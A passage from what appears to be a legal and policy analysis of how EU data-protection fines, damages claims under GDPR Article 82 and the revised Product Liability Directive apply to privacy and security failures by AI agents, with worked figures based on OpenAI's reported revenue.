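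Some companies may also use privacy as an excuse to delete embarrassing evidence. Reed and colleagues warn that problems a bank finds while monitoring for its financial regulator can expose it to liability under both the GDPR and the AI Act. An authority should therefore be as suspicious of a company that kept almost nothing as of one that kept everything. For most agents, a reasonable compromise is to keep a detailed record of actions but store content only briefly. Agents that can cause grave harm justify keeping more, provided very few people can read it.

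### What a maximum fine would cost

OpenAI's revenue in 2025, its last full financial year, was about $13 billion, according to press reports. The table compares the maximum fines based on that figure with those based on its 2023 revenue, as stated in the Garante's 2024 decision.

| Financial year | OpenAI's turnover | Maximum at 2%, including security failures | Maximum at 4%, including breaches of the basic principles |
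|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €948 million | €19 million | €38 million |
| 2025 | About $13 billion | About $260 million | About $520 million |

The maximum fines grew roughly thirteenfold in two years because they are percentages of turnover in the year before the decision, not the year of the infringement. A slow case against a fast-growing developer can therefore end in a larger fine.

Two percent of a large company's annual turnover is about a week's revenue, and 4% is about two weeks'. A fine of that size would hurt, particularly if the company were losing money, but investors who expect rapid growth might accept it as a cost of releasing a product early.

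Authorities rarely impose the maximum fine. In 2024 Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 40% of what it could have imposed. By 2025 OpenAI was earning about $36 million a day, so the same fine would have cost it roughly half a day's revenue. In 2023 Ireland's DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of the company's annual revenue, for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Suppose a safeguard would cost OpenAI $20 million and completely prevent a particular security failure. If the only cost of skipping it were a possible $260 million fine, the safeguard would pay for itself when the chance of that fine exceeded 7.7%, about one in 13. If the fine were €15 million, the company would save money by skipping the safeguard even if the fine were certain.

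The chance of a fine seems to be low. In January 2025 noyb calculated from official figures that an average of 1.3% of cases before EU authorities ended in a fine. In Spain, the AEPD's fines in breach cases came to about €19 million in 2025, or about €7,000 for each breach notice it received that year. This rough estimate is a poor guide to what a major developer would pay, because most of the organisations were much smaller than OpenAI. But it suggests that a typical company would not spend much on an agent's security just to avoid a fine.

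Fines may deter companies that use agents more than those that develop them. The maximum fine for a security failure is at least €10 million, twice the annual turnover of a business that earns €5 million. Fines must be proportionate, so no authority should impose close to that on such a small business, but fear of a fine may still lead it to restrict its agent. The developer could fix the fault for everyone but has less to fear relative to its size.

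A ban could cost a developer more than a fine. If Europe provided a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, a three-month EU-wide ban would cost it about $650 million in sales, more than the maximum fine. A ban in Italy alone would cost much less, but a credible threat to switch off an agent until its developer restricts it is probably a better deterrent than a fine imposed several years later.

### Fines collected and overturned

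Companies also know they may never have to pay their fines. EU authorities have fined Clearview, OpenAI and Luka, the maker of Replika, a total of €115.7 million and may have collected none of it.

These cases are not typical of GDPR fines, because Clearview has no European office and OpenAI won on jurisdiction. A developer with a large Dublin office could not expect the same result, though it could expect a delay. Under Irish law the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal can postpone payment for years.

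Authorities also have far less money for legal disputes than the companies they regulate. The DPC's budget in 2024 was about €28 million, roughly what OpenAI earned in a day in 2025. In Ireland, at least, fines go to the state, so the DPC cannot use them to hire more investigators.

Neither Replit nor Anthropic made its changes because of a privacy fine. Companies have other reasons to fix their agents, including the risk of losing customers. Those reasons are weaker when the victims are not customers, such as the people who write to an agent's user, so regulators are most needed in those cases.

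### Claims for damages

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can also sue a controller or processor for the harm an infringement causes them. They can claim for distress as well as lost money, and they do not have to wait for an authority to act. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that the claimant must prove some harm beyond the infringement itself.

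In a later ruling, *juris* (2024), a company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, and blamed an employee for not following instructions. The court held that this did not free the company from liability. The same would probably apply if a company blamed an agent for not following instructions, since it is hard to see why software should excuse the company when an employee does not.

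In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), staff at a German electronics shop gave a customer's documents to the wrong person but got them back within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not harm if the other person never learned what the documents contained. If an agent emails a file to a stranger who deletes it unopened, the person it concerns may therefore have no claim, though the claim would be much stronger if the stranger had read it.

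Individual awards are often small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data can itself be harm, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. At that rate, the 200 customers of a pharmacy whose agent disclosed their orders would receive €20,000 in total, although a list of medicines might justify more. If an agent exposed the data of five million people, €100 each would come to €500 million, about the size of OpenAI's maximum fine.

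Few victims will sue over €100, and many will never learn that an agent exposed their data. EU law allows approved organisations to sue on behalf of groups of consumers, which makes large claims more realistic. For a widely used agent, such a claim could be a greater threat than a fine, because the cost rises with the number of victims and has no fixed maximum.

Article 82 also helps people who don't know which company caused the failure. If several controllers or processors are responsible for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can recover the others' shares. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. Article 82 does not cover a developer that never handled the data.

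The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may fill part of that gap. Jenkins and colleagues note that it treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker can be liable even without being at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants must generally show that the product was defective and caused their loss. It covers the destruction of data unless the data was used for professional purposes. A family whose agent erased its photographs could therefore have a claim for any resulting financial loss, while a business in Lemkin's position would have to rely on its contract.
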